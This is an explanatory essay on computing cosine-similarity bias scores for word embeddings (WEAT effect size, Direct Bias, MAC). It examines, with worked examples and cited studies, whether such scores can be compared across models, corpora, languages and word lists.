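# Whether cosine-similarity bias scores for word embeddings can be compared across models, corpora and word lists

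## How cosine bias scores are computed and what it means to compare them

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. A computer program learns the vector from the contexts in which the word occurs in a large body of text, called the corpus, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Developers have used embeddings as a rough representation of meaning in web search, translation and the sorting of CVs. But embeddings also pick up the stereotypes of the people who wrote the text. In many models, for example, the vector for "nurse" is closer to the vector for "she" than to the one for "he".

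Since 2016, researchers have summarized bias in word embeddings as single numbers, many of them based on the angle between vectors. They first used these scores to show that bias existed. They now cite them to claim that one model is more biased than another, that a stereotype faded between two decades, or that a debiasing method (a procedure for removing bias from the vectors) worked. These claims all compare scores, and a comparison can be wrong even when every score in it is calculated correctly.

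### Words as vectors

The best-known early embeddings come from word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. It trains a small network to predict either a word from its neighbours on both sides or the neighbours from the word. The network adjusts a vector for each word as it trains, and these vectors are kept as the embeddings. GloVe, a method from Stanford, starts from counts of how often words appear near each other. Both methods give each word exactly one vector, often of 300 numbers, however many meanings it has, so "pilot" the aviator and "pilot" the trial episode of a television series have the same vector.

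*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to fill in hidden words from the text to the left and right. The vector it produces for a word depends on the surrounding sentence, so "pilot" gets different vectors in two different sentences even if it means an aviator in both. Anyone measuring bias therefore has to decide which vector to use for each word. One common solution is to place every word in a bland template such as "this is a ...". *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which runs ten standard bias tests on seven models, some with one vector per word and some with context-dependent vectors, instead takes word-level vectors from the final layer. As a result, two people can test BERT with the same word lists but put different vectors into the formula.

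To compare two vectors u and v, nearly everyone in this literature uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues object that a vector's length carries information and that a bias measure should keep it. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) reply that some applications, such as document clustering, use the cosine directly, so bias in the cosine matters there whatever else the lengths encode. That seems right for those applications, but it is a weaker answer for systems that use the whole vector.

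### The per-word association and WEAT

A high cosine between "nurse" and "woman" proves little by itself. As Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to humans. The suspicious thing is a difference between the two. So most scores need two kinds of words: target words, whose bias is in question, such as occupations, and attribute words, which stand for the groups, such as "he" and "she". For a target word w and two attribute lists A and B, the per-word association is

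s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

The score is meant to measure which group a single word is more closely associated with, and by how much. It uses lists of attribute words instead of single ones because individual words are noisy. For example, "man" can also be an exclamation or a verb.

Take four occupations, with male words as list A and female words as list B, and suppose that a model gives these associations:

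- engineer: 0.10
- pilot: 0.06
- nurse: −0.12
- librarian: −0.04

The figure for "engineer" means its average cosine is 0.10 higher with the male words than with the female words, for example 0.30 against 0.20. Positive scores indicate a male lean here only because the male list came first, and swapping the lists would flip every sign.

The most widely used score combines such numbers. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which appeared in *Science* in 2017, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair, for instance, flower names with pleasant words. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two lists of target words, X and Y, and computes an effect size:

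d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The effect size d is meant to measure how cleanly the two target lists separate in their leaning towards A or B. With engineer and pilot as X, and nurse and librarian as Y, the group means are 0.08 and −0.08, a difference of 0.16. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four words' scores, 0.086, gives a d of 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

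That division cancels out the size of the associations. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, give a toy example with associations of 0.5, 0.3, −0.6 and −0.3. The group means are 0.85 apart, more than five times the distance in the occupation example, but d is still about 1.9.

The denominator of d can also be computed in two ways. The 0.086 comes from dividing the summed squares by n, the number of words, as *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) does. Much statistical software divides by n − 1 instead, which gives a standard deviation of 0.099 and a d of 1.61 for the same words and model. The original formula specifies only "std-dev", which allows either. With eight words in each list, a common size, the difference shrinks to about 3 per cent, so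 the choice matters mostly for short lists.

A large d could still arise by chance, so WEAT includes a permutation test. Its test statistic is the sum of the associations in X minus the sum in Y, here 0.16 − (−0.16) = 0.32. The analyst pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger value than the original. Four words allow six splits, with values of 0.32, 0.12, 0.04, −0.04, −0.12 and −0.32. None exceeds 0.32, so the printed formula gives p = 0, while the more cautious convention of counting ties gives p = 1/6. Four words are too few for either p-value to be very informative.

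Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a recruitment study, compared 20 job adverts in "agentic" language (assertive, competitive) with 20 in "communal" language (warm, cooperative). These 40 adverts allow nearly 138 billion splits, and the study drew 2,000 of them at random.

The p-value applies only to the words on the lists. As Caliskan and colleagues write, "the 'subjects' in our experiments are words, not people". In their ten tests on a GloVe model, d ranged from 1.06 to 1.81. For male and female names paired with career and family words, the model scored 1.81 and human participants had scored 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues expressly decline to treat the two sets of numbers as directly comparable, so these scores do not show that the model is two and a half times as biased as people. Schröder and colleagues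 (2024) add that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that one is absent.

### Direct Bias and MAC

WEAT needs two opposed lists of targets. Direct Bias, the score that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, needs only one. It starts from a bias direction, a single direction in the space that is supposed to run from one gender to the other. The simplest candidate is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". But other pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son", give somewhat different directions, partly because words have stray meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation and not "grandmother" it). So they took the differences for ten pairs and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Call that direction g. For a list N of words that ought to be neutral,

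Direct Bias = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c over all w in N

The score is meant to measure how far supposedly neutral words lean along the gender direction, toward either male or female. The absolute value keeps a male-leaning "engineer" from cancelling a female-leaning "nurse". The exponent c sets how strict the score is. At c = 1 a word counts in proportion to its cosine, and at c = 0 any nonzero cosine counts as full bias.

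Bolukbasi and colleagues found a Direct Bias of 0.08, with c = 1, for 327 occupations in a word2vec model of Google News, and read this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, the square root of 2/(300π). Real word vectors are not random, so this baseline is rough, but the occupations score somewhat less than twice as high. The projections of individual occupations are better evidence, because their order along the she–he direction correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is.

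Both scores handle two groups at a time. For race and religion Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, wanted a score that takes any number of lists, and came up with MAC. The letters stand for "mean average cosine similarity", an unfortunate name, because the formula averages cosine distances, that is, 1 minus the cosine:

MAC = mean of (1 − cos(w, a)), first over the words a in each attribute list, then over all lists and all target words w

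This score is meant to measure how close the target words are overall to words they should be unrelated to. Manzini and colleagues interpret a value nearer to 1 as less bias. They also reverse the roles, as some of the WEAT tests do, using group words like "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" as targets and stereotypes like "violent" or "greedy" as attributes.

Unlike the other scores, MAC does not compare one group with another. In the earlier example, "engineer" has a cosine of 0.30 to the male words and 0.20 to the female words, so its distances are 0.70 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.75. If both cosines were 0.25, the word would lean neither way and its per-word association would drop from 0.10 to 0, but the mean distance would still be 0.75. If both original cosines rose by 0.30, to 0.60 and 0.50, the lean towards male would be unchanged, but the mean distance would fall to 0.45, which counts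 as more bias.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak make the related complaint that the calculation makes no real use of the division into attribute lists. In the religion data, "muslim" has a distance of 0.52 to "uneducated", which is on the list of Muslim stereotypes, and 0.45 to "conservative", which is on the list of Christian ones. Both distances lower the score, although only the first pairing is a stereotype according to the study's lists.

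| Score | Words it needs | Possible range | Value read as "no bias" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-word association | one target, two attribute lists | −2 to 2 | 0 |
| WEAT effect size d | two target lists, two attribute lists | −2 to 2 | 0 |
| Direct Bias (c = 1) | one target list, word pairs for the direction | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| MAC | one target list, any number of attribute lists | 0 to 2 | 1 |

Other formulas are also in use, such as SAME, proposed by the Bielefeld group around Schröder, and papers sometimes use the labels in the table for different calculations. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses "WEAT" for per-word associations and puts the female words first, so a positive score means female. In *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (2025), a "WEAT score" is a group's average score with pleasant words minus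 its average with unpleasant words. Neither paper divides by the standard deviation, so their scores are not on the same scale as a d of 1.86.

### Three kinds of comparison

The most obvious comparison is between two models' scores on the same words, which people make when choosing a model. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audits embedding models for job recommendation using an average cosine similarity over 28 professions, where a higher score means less bias. LaBSE scores lowest, at 0.383. The study warns against taking that at face value, because LaBSE's similarities run from roughly 0.35 to 0.45, while those of E5, another model family, run from 0.58 to 0.78. It attributes this difference to anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into a narrow range of directions, rather than to bias. It therefore relies on comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base model.

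Tests of debiasing also compare two models, the original vectors and the treated ones. Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on Reddit posts from the United States and applied two treatments, "hard" debiasing, which removes the bias component, and "soft" debiasing, which only shrinks it. For gender, MAC rose from 0.623 to 0.700 with the hard version and 0.747 with the soft one. For religion, the hard version raised it more, from 0.859 to 0.934, compared with 0.894 for the soft one. They concluded that the procedure decreases bias. *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) likewise takes a rise in MAC as evidence that its method works. Given the "engineer" arithmetic above, a rise in MAC shows that target and attribute words have moved apart, but not necessarily that the groups have become more equal.

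Historians and social scientists compare **the same words in models trained on two corpora** to study how the texts differ. Caliskan and colleagues suggested that WEAT might give access to the implicit associations of historic populations. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), a thesis, compares a model of historical Caribbean newspapers with a word2vec model of modern news. Manual labour is associated with women in the old newspapers and more with men in the modern news. Ideally, the training method and all its settings would be the same for both models so that only the text differs, but this is hard to guarantee when one of the models is off-the-shelf.

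In practice, a comparison often changes both the embedding method and the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the she–he direction in their Google News model and again in a GloVe model of web pages, which differs in both respects. The rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Changing both the method and the corpus makes this agreement stronger evidence, because the pattern held despite both changes. If the rankings had disagreed, it would have been impossible to tell which change was responsible.

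The third comparison is between **two word lists in one model**. The 2017 *Science* paper took the names from a well-known experiment with fictitious job applications, 16 typical of white Americans and 16 typical of Black Americans, and measured their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. With 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, d was 1.50. With a newer set of eight and eight, it was 1.28. The model, the names and the prejudice being measured were the same both times. Saying that a model is more biased about gender than about race involves the same kind of comparison, except that all the lists change at once.

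### Sign, ranking and magnitude

The weakest claim of agreement between two results is that they have the same sign, as when "nurse" leans female in both. A claim about ranking is that both put the words in the same order, from most male to most female. A claim about magnitude is that the scores themselves match, or that one is larger than the other by a meaningful amount. Three invented models, compared with the occupation example, show how results can agree in one of these ways but not another.

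| Model | engineer | pilot | nurse | librarian | Difference of group means | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 1.86 |
| Halved | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.86 |
| Reordered | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 1.79 |
| Shifted | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.86 |

The halved model gives every word the same sign as the original and ranks the words in the same order. It is half as biased as the original by the per-word associations, but equally biased by d. The reordered model keeps the signs but changes the ranking, with "librarian" now the most female word instead of "nurse". The shifted model keeps the ranking and the same d, but all four occupations now lean male. So two models can share a ranking without sharing signs, and the effect size d alone cannot distinguish a model in which "nurse" leans female from one in which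 it leans male but less than "engineer" does.

There are published claims at all three levels. The Caribbean finding about manual labour concerns which gender the work is more associated with, so it depends on little more than the sign of the score. The rank correlation of 0.81 between two models uses only the order of the scores. Caliskan and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim. They report a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words (here divided by a standard deviation over the attribute words) and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. That correlation depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, but doubling every score would not change it.

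"More biased than" is always a claim about magnitude, even when no number is attached. Most uses of the scores depend on such claims. A buyer who picks the model with the lower score relies on magnitude, and so does a researcher who reports that debiasing reduced bias without reversing it. A curve that shows a stereotype weakening year by year depends on dozens of such comparisons, each of which assumes that 0.10 means the same thing in one year's vectors as in the next. As a precaution, the Japanese study randomly redraws its lists of domain words and gender words for every year, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score, which gives some indication of how much the curve depends on the choice of words. Resampling the words doesn't change each year's vectors, so the curve still reflects any change in the geometry of the space from one year to the next.

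## The case for comparing WEAT effect sizes as they stand

A cosine difference of 0.10 may mean different things in two models. The WEAT effect size, d, adjusts for this by dividing the difference by the spread of associations in the same model. Many researchers therefore compare d across models, corpora and languages without further adjustment.

### The argument for a common scale

The halved model in the earlier occupation example had the same d as the original, which is an argument for comparing effect sizes directly. If one training method packs vectors closer together than another, associations can shrink as they did in that example even though both models have learned the same stereotypes. In that case, a score that ignores the shrinkage compares the models more fairly.

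Psychologists solve a similar problem with Cohen's d, the difference between the means of two groups divided by a standard deviation. It has no units, so they can compare a study that records reaction times in milliseconds with one that uses a seven-point questionnaire. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* cites these thresholds for WEAT, and *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) uses the upper two for a version of the test adapted to context-dependent vectors. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of several languages, calls the score "Cohen's effect size d".

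The argument also depends on where the word lists come from, because a researcher who could pick any words for a test could probably get almost any score. Caliskan and colleagues took theirs from earlier psychological studies, mostly Implicit Association Tests that had already found the expected associations in people. They also used ready-made GloVe vectors instead of training their own, which left them fewer choices to make. If everyone runs the same lists on different models, a difference in d should come from the models.

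### Ten tests on a GloVe model

The table gives the effect sizes from the 2017 paper next to Cohen's d from the human tests. Two rows have no human figure because their names come from the experiment with fictitious job applicants, which was not an Implicit Association Test.

| Target lists | Attribute lists | Words per target list | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
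| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| White and Black American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Names from the job experiment | pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | – | 1.50 |
| Names from the job experiment | pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | – | 1.28 |
| Male and female names | career, family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | male, female words | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
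| Science, arts | male, female words | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical illness | temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young and old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

All ten associations run in the expected direction, and the largest p-value is 0.018. The result does not depend on GloVe. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) repeated the experiments with word2vec vectors trained on Google News and again found large, significant effects throughout. The gender associations of occupation words correlated at 0.88 between the two models.

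The vectors also match data from outside the text. Besides the 0.90 correlation with employment figures for occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the gender associations of 50 first names that both sexes use, such as "Kelly" and "Casey", and the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 US census. So the vectors contain real information about gender. But both correlations compare words within a single model, and they use a different score from d. They support a ranking of occupations in GloVe, but don't show that a d of 1.5 in one model means more bias than a d of 1.3 in another.

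The human figures allow a rough check on magnitude. If d measured the strength of an association the way the human tests do, the last two columns of the table should be positively correlated. Across the eight tests with both figures, the correlation is −0.14. It rises to 0.53 without the career–family test, which gave the weakest result in people and the strongest in GloVe. Eight tests are too few for a firm conclusion, and the human samples ranged from 26 people to about 43,000. Still, the table is much better evidence that these associations exist than of which are stronger.

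### Twenty-five languages and their speakers

The best empirical support for comparing d across languages comes from Lewis and Lupyan (2020). They tested whether people hold a stronger career–family stereotype if their language more strongly associates men with career and women with family. They measured people's stereotypes using 656,636 results from an online Implicit Association Test, averaged by country and adjusted for age, gender and the order of the tasks. They then had the test's words translated and computed d in models trained on Wikipedia in 25 languages and on film and television subtitles in 20.

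The languages' effect sizes correlated with their speakers' test results at 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles. When the Wikipedia models used only articles originally written in each language, the correlation rose to 0.60. In a news item from Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan summarized the finding as "languages with greater gender biases tend to have speakers with greater gender biases".

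If differences in d between languages were pure noise, these correlations should be near zero. They are imprecise, though, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.11 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia figure. In both corpora, d also had no reliable correlation with what participants said when asked directly about men, women, careers and families. Lewis and Lupyan acknowledge that critics have questioned the reliability and validity of the Implicit Association Test.

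In Lewis and Lupyan's study, the effect size from subtitles correlated at only 0.51 with the one from Wikipedia across the languages that had both kinds of model. Lewis and Lupyan describe the estimates as similar because the average was practically the same in both corpora, but individual languages can rank differently even when the averages are equal. The two kinds of text may really differ in how stereotyped they are. Either way, a general trend across 25 languages is better supported than a claim that one particular language is more biased than another.

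The study also used a slightly different formula for languages with grammatical gender. It compared words of matching gender, such as Spanish "hombre" (man) with "niños" (male children) and "mujer" (woman) with "niñas" (female children). That seems a sensible precaution, but it means that a Spanish d and an English d are not calculated in quite the same way.

A preregistered follow-up avoided this problem by comparing British with American English. Lewis and Lupyan trained a model for each dialect, using the same algorithm and equal amounts of text, and ran 31 association tests. Speakers of the dialect with the larger d also tended to have the stronger association, with a correlation of about 0.3. This correlation is weak, but it is closer to the evidence needed to justify comparing effect sizes, since the word lists and training method were the same for both dialects.

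### Children's and adults' language

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, compared seven collections of English text totalling about 65 million words. The collections included the speech of young children, their parents' speech to them, telephone conversations between adults, and books and screen transcripts for both age groups. In each collection, they tested whether women were closer than men to words for good, home, arts and reading, and men closer to words for bad, work, science and maths. The resulting 28 effect sizes averaged 0.57.

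The average effect size for each corpus ranged from 0.27 in children's film and television to 1.02 in telephone conversations. The adult corpora averaged 0.16 higher than the child corpora, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Charlesworth and colleagues concluded that the stereotypes were consistent in magnitude.

They also ran a control test on whether musical instruments are nicer than weapons, a question on which nobody expects children and adults to disagree. In every corpus, d was between 1.32 and 1.50, though the largest corpus had nearly twenty times as many words as the smallest. In Caliskan's GloVe model, trained on 840 billion words, d was 1.53. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that d can stay stable across very different texts when the underlying association is stable.

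The conclusion about gender is less certain. The 95 per cent interval for the gap between adult and child language runs from −0.18 to 0.51, so the true gap could be nearly as large as the average stereotype. Failing to find a difference does not show that two magnitudes match, particularly when the individual effect sizes have standard errors of about 0.4. In parents' speech, for example, the home–work stereotype had an effect size of −0.13, a slight reversal.

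The ranking of the corpora may also depend on which stereotypes are averaged. *Assessing the Prevalence and Strength of Gender Associations*, a conference poster by Youn, Wu and colleagues (2020) from the same research group, used nine associations and found the strongest effects in adult books. With four associations, adult books came third, behind the telephone conversations and children's books, but the poster may not have covered all the same texts.

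Charlesworth and colleagues also had to adapt the word lists, because three-year-olds don't use words like "calculus". Their science list includes "spaceship", and their female list includes "mommy" and "grandma". The changes were reasonable, but they weaken the argument that psychologists have already tried the lists on people.

### Synthetic text in Hindi

Researchers still compare effect sizes this way. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of 540 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of machine-generated text in ten Indian languages, intended for training language models. To check it for bias, they trained word embeddings on different styles of Hindi text, using a million samples per style, and ran WEAT with their own lists of 18 to 20 words. They took scores above about 1.0 as a sign of stronger stereotyping.

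Gender bias was highest in stories, with a WEAT effect size of 1.58. Religious bias reached 1.73 in how-to articles, compared with 1.30 in textbook-style passages. Caste bias ranged from 0.56 to 1.09. These figures could help a developer decide which styles to rewrite or leave out.

Manoj and colleagues also used the scores to judge whether their methods reduced bias. For religion in textbook-style Hindi, d was 1.43 in the source web pages and 1.14 in the synthetic text, so they concluded that the synthetic text was less biased. In a separate small experiment, they replaced some stereotyped passages with ones that reversed the stereotype, and d fell from 1.34 to 1.29. They called this replacement a scalable way to reduce bias. Near the top of the scale, a small change in d can reflect a larger change in the associations, so the drop of 0.05 may be less negligible than it looks.

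### How far the score resembles Cohen's d

Cohen's d usually divides by the spread within each group. WEAT divides by the spread over both lists together, which includes the gap between the lists, so a wider gap raises both the numerator and the denominator.

For two lists of equal length, the relation is exact. Let Δ be the difference between the two means, and σ² the average of the variances within the lists. Each list's mean lies Δ/2 from the overall mean, which adds Δ²/4 to the variance, so the variance over both lists is σ² + Δ²/4. Now let δ = Δ/σ, the difference in units of within-group spread, which is what Cohen's d usually expresses. Then

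d = Δ / √(σ² + Δ²/4) = δ / √(1 + δ²/4)

| Difference in units of within-group spread (δ) | WEAT effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.96 |

δ and d nearly agree up to about 0.8, so the labels "small", "medium" and "large" carry over well enough. Above that, d rises more and more slowly towards its maximum of 2. For example, increasing δ from 4 to 10 adds only 0.17 to d.

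Charlesworth and colleagues instead liken the WEAT score to the D score of the Implicit Association Test. That is a closer match because D divides by the standard deviation of a person's response times in both conditions combined, and so has the same maximum.

The squeeze matters for several of the results above. Solving the formula for δ gives δ = d/√(1 − d²/4), which undoes it. For male and female names with career and family words, Lewis and Lupyan list effect sizes from four English models and call their own two comparable to the earlier ones:

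| Training text | d | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 1.65 | 2.9 |
| Wikipedia | 1.78 | 3.9 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 1.81 | 4.3 |
| Google News | 1.89 | 5.8 |

The highest score is 15 per cent above the lowest when measured by d, but twice the lowest when measured by δ, which is in units of within-group spread. These δ values assume a standard deviation that divides by n, which fits the maximum d of 2.0 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues state. If the Google News calculation had divided by n − 1, its δ would be 9.0 instead of 5.8, because a small change in d near its maximum corresponds to a large change in δ.

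Lewis and Lupyan's comparison of 25 languages largely avoids this problem. It used general words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, which don't translate, and its scores stayed below about 1, where δ is at most 1.15. With the same career and family words, English Wikipedia therefore scored 1.78 using names but no more than about 1 using general gender words.

The Hindi figures show how division compresses the scores, because Manoj and colleagues report a second number beside each d, which they call the WEAT score. It appears to be the test statistic before any division.

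| Comparison | Fall in d | Fall in the undivided score | Fall in δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages to synthetic text | 20% (1.43 to 1.14) | 31% (1.35 to 0.93) | 32% |
| Before and after the replacements | 4% (1.34 to 1.29) | 7% (1.11 to 1.03) | 6% |

In both cases d understates the proportional change, and correcting for this compression brings it close to the change in the score before division by the standard deviation. The synthetic text therefore differs from the web pages more than its effect size suggests, but the replacements still achieved very little.

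WEAT's effect size also differs from Cohen's d in a way that no formula can correct. The spread in a psychological study usually describes variation among people, whom the researchers treat as a sample of some population, whereas the spread in WEAT describes variation among words that a researcher chose. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that word embeddings offer no way to observe variation between the people who wrote the text. Eight near-synonyms will tend to have similar associations, which makes the spread small and d large, while a more varied list with the same average gives a lower d.

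### What happens when every association is halved

Multiply every per-word association by the same positive number c. Both group means change by a factor of c, and so does the standard deviation:

(c × mean over X − c × mean over Y) / (c × standard deviation) = d

The c cancels. It drops out of the permutation test as well, because the statistic for every possible split changes by the same factor.

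This complicates using d to test debiasing. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) follows the common practice of treating an effect size closer to zero as evidence of a weaker stereotype. But a method that halved every association would leave d unchanged and so appear to do nothing. Methods that shrink a bias component instead of removing it could similarly leave d almost unchanged.

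The opposite error is possible too. Suppose a treatment changes "engineer" from 0.10 to 0.18, "pilot" from 0.06 to −0.02, "nurse" from −0.12 to −0.18 and "librarian" from −0.04 to 0.02. The group means are still 0.08 and −0.08, and the two most stereotyped words, "engineer" and "nurse", have become more so. Yet d falls from 1.86 to 1.25 because the scores within each list are now more spread out, and this fall would usually be read as a sign that the treatment worked.

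Cohen's d also ignores a change of scale, because an effect should not depend on whether time is measured in seconds or milliseconds. Whether this helps in WEAT depends on why the scale changed. Dividing by the spread is useful if one model has smaller associations only because its vectors are more crowded, but it hides the result if the associations shrank because a debiasing method worked. With two unrelated models, it is often hard to know which explanation applies. In a before-and-after test, the treatment is usually the only thing that changed, so d is a poor choice there, at least on its own. Reporting the undivided difference beside it, as Manoj and colleagues do, takes no extra work.

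### A test for detecting bias

Defenders of WEAT can answer that most of these objections miss its purpose, which is to find out whether a known human bias appears in word embeddings. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a strong association scores 1.8 or 1.9. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede that distances between word vectors have no intuitive interpretation, but add that their results "do not depend on attaching meaning to these distances". They claim that the associations match human ones across many categories, with low p-values and high effect sizes. Neither the compression of effect sizes near 2 nor the cancelling of c creates an association where there was none.

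This seems right as a defence of the 2017 findings. It does little to support the comparisons that followed, because a test that only detects a pattern gives no grounds for saying that one language or corpus has more of it. Caliskan and colleagues also went beyond detection by suggesting that their methods could quickly find differences in bias between demographic groups, given enough text by members of each. Other users also want the test both to detect bias and to measure it. According to *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which offers such tests for European languages, the effect size may indicate the "presence and magnitude of bias", but it could also be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed in the space.

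## The case for formal requirements, and which scores meet them

Schröder and colleagues (2024) focus on measuring bias rather than detecting it. They define bias in terms of word vectors, set out two requirements for any score used to call one model more biased than another, and prove which scores meet them. The per-word association, the WEAT effect size and the Direct Bias each fail one of the two. In *The SAME Score*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022) apply the same requirements to MAC, which fails both.

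Unlike an experimental result, a proof holds for every model and corpus, including models that nobody has trained yet. But it is only as convincing as the definition it starts from.

### What counts as bias

The definition covers words that ought to be neutral between the groups. "Aunt" is female by definition, so there is nothing wrong with its being close to "she", but "nurse" should not lean either way. Write s(w, A) for the mean cosine between a target word w and the attribute words in list A. Then w is biased if, for some pair of groups,

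s(w, A) > s(w, B)

This extends the idea behind the per-word association to any number of groups. Each word in an attribute list should also have a counterpart in each of the other lists that differs only in the group it stands for, such as "she" for "he".

A set of target words is biased if at least one word in it is. If someone corrected the scores of "engineer", "pilot" and "nurse" in the occupation example to exactly 0 but left "librarian" at −0.04, the set would still be biased. Opposite biases don't cancel, so a set with one word at 0.10 and another at −0.10 contains two biased words even though their scores average to 0.

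*Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) names two ways a set of words can be biased and measures both in language models. Skew means that the words lean towards the same group on average, for example if every occupation is somewhat male. Stereotype means that different words lean differently, for example if "engineer" is male and "nurse" female. The original occupation example shows only stereotype, because its four associations average 0. A model that gave all four jobs an association of 0.15 would show only skew. The shifted model, with associations from 0.03 to 0.25, shows both.

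Skew and stereotype can move in opposite directions. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tested models on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and found that models with more stereotype tended to have less skew. One of their two remedies removed skew but made stereotype worse. The other, which trained BERT further on gender-balanced text, reduced both, so a trade-off isn't inevitable. But a score that responds to only one kind of bias could make a remedy look successful when it had reduced that kind and increased the other.

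### The two requirements

The first requirement concerns the ends of the scale. Let b(T, A, B) be the score of a set of target words T for the groups A and B. Schröder and colleagues call the score magnitude-comparable if, for sets T of a fixed size,

max over T of b(T, A, B) = b_max and min over T of b(T, A, B) = b_min, for every choice of A and B

The largest and smallest possible scores must not depend on the attribute vectors. The vectors for "he" and "she" differ between models, and if that difference changes the highest score a target word could get, the models' scores are on different scales. The maximum here is over all possible target vectors, including those that don't correspond to a word in the model.

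The second requirement concerns the value that people read as "no bias", written b₀. A score is unbiased-trustworthy if

b(T, A, B) = b₀ if and only if s(w, A) = s(w, B) for every word w in T

The "if and only if" means that a set must get the value b₀ when none of its words is biased and a different value when even one is. With more than two groups, a set gets b₀ only if each word is equally similar to all of them.

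Schröder and colleagues prove in the 2021 version of their preprint that a trustworthy score responds to both skew and stereotype. If the words lean towards one group on average, at least one of them must lean that way. If two words have different associations, those associations can't both be 0. In either case the set contains a biased word, so a trustworthy score can't equal b₀. Responding to both skew and stereotype doesn't guarantee that a score is trustworthy, but a score that misses either one can be ruled out.

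### The per-word association

The per-word association meets the second requirement because it is the difference between s(w, A) and s(w, B), which is 0 exactly when the two are equal.

It fails the first. The cosine of two vectors is the dot product of the same vectors scaled to length 1. The mean cosine between w and the words in A is therefore the dot product of the scaled w with â, the mean of the scaled vectors in A. Writing b̂ for the corresponding mean of B and ŵ for the scaled w,

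s(w, A, B) = ŵ · â − ŵ · b̂ = ŵ · (â − b̂) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The last factor is the group distance, the length of the difference between the two mean vectors, which does not depend on the target word. Since a cosine lies between -1 and 1, every word's score lies between minus the group distance and the group distance. A word reaches the maximum if its vector points in exactly the direction from b̂ to â.

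When one list contains only "he" and the other only "she", the maximum association equals the group distance, √(2 − 2 cos(he, she)). If the two words have a cosine of 0.7 in one model and 0.9 in another, the maximum is 0.77 in the first and 0.45 in the second. An association of 0.10 for "engineer" is then 13 per cent of the maximum in the first model and 22 per cent in the second.

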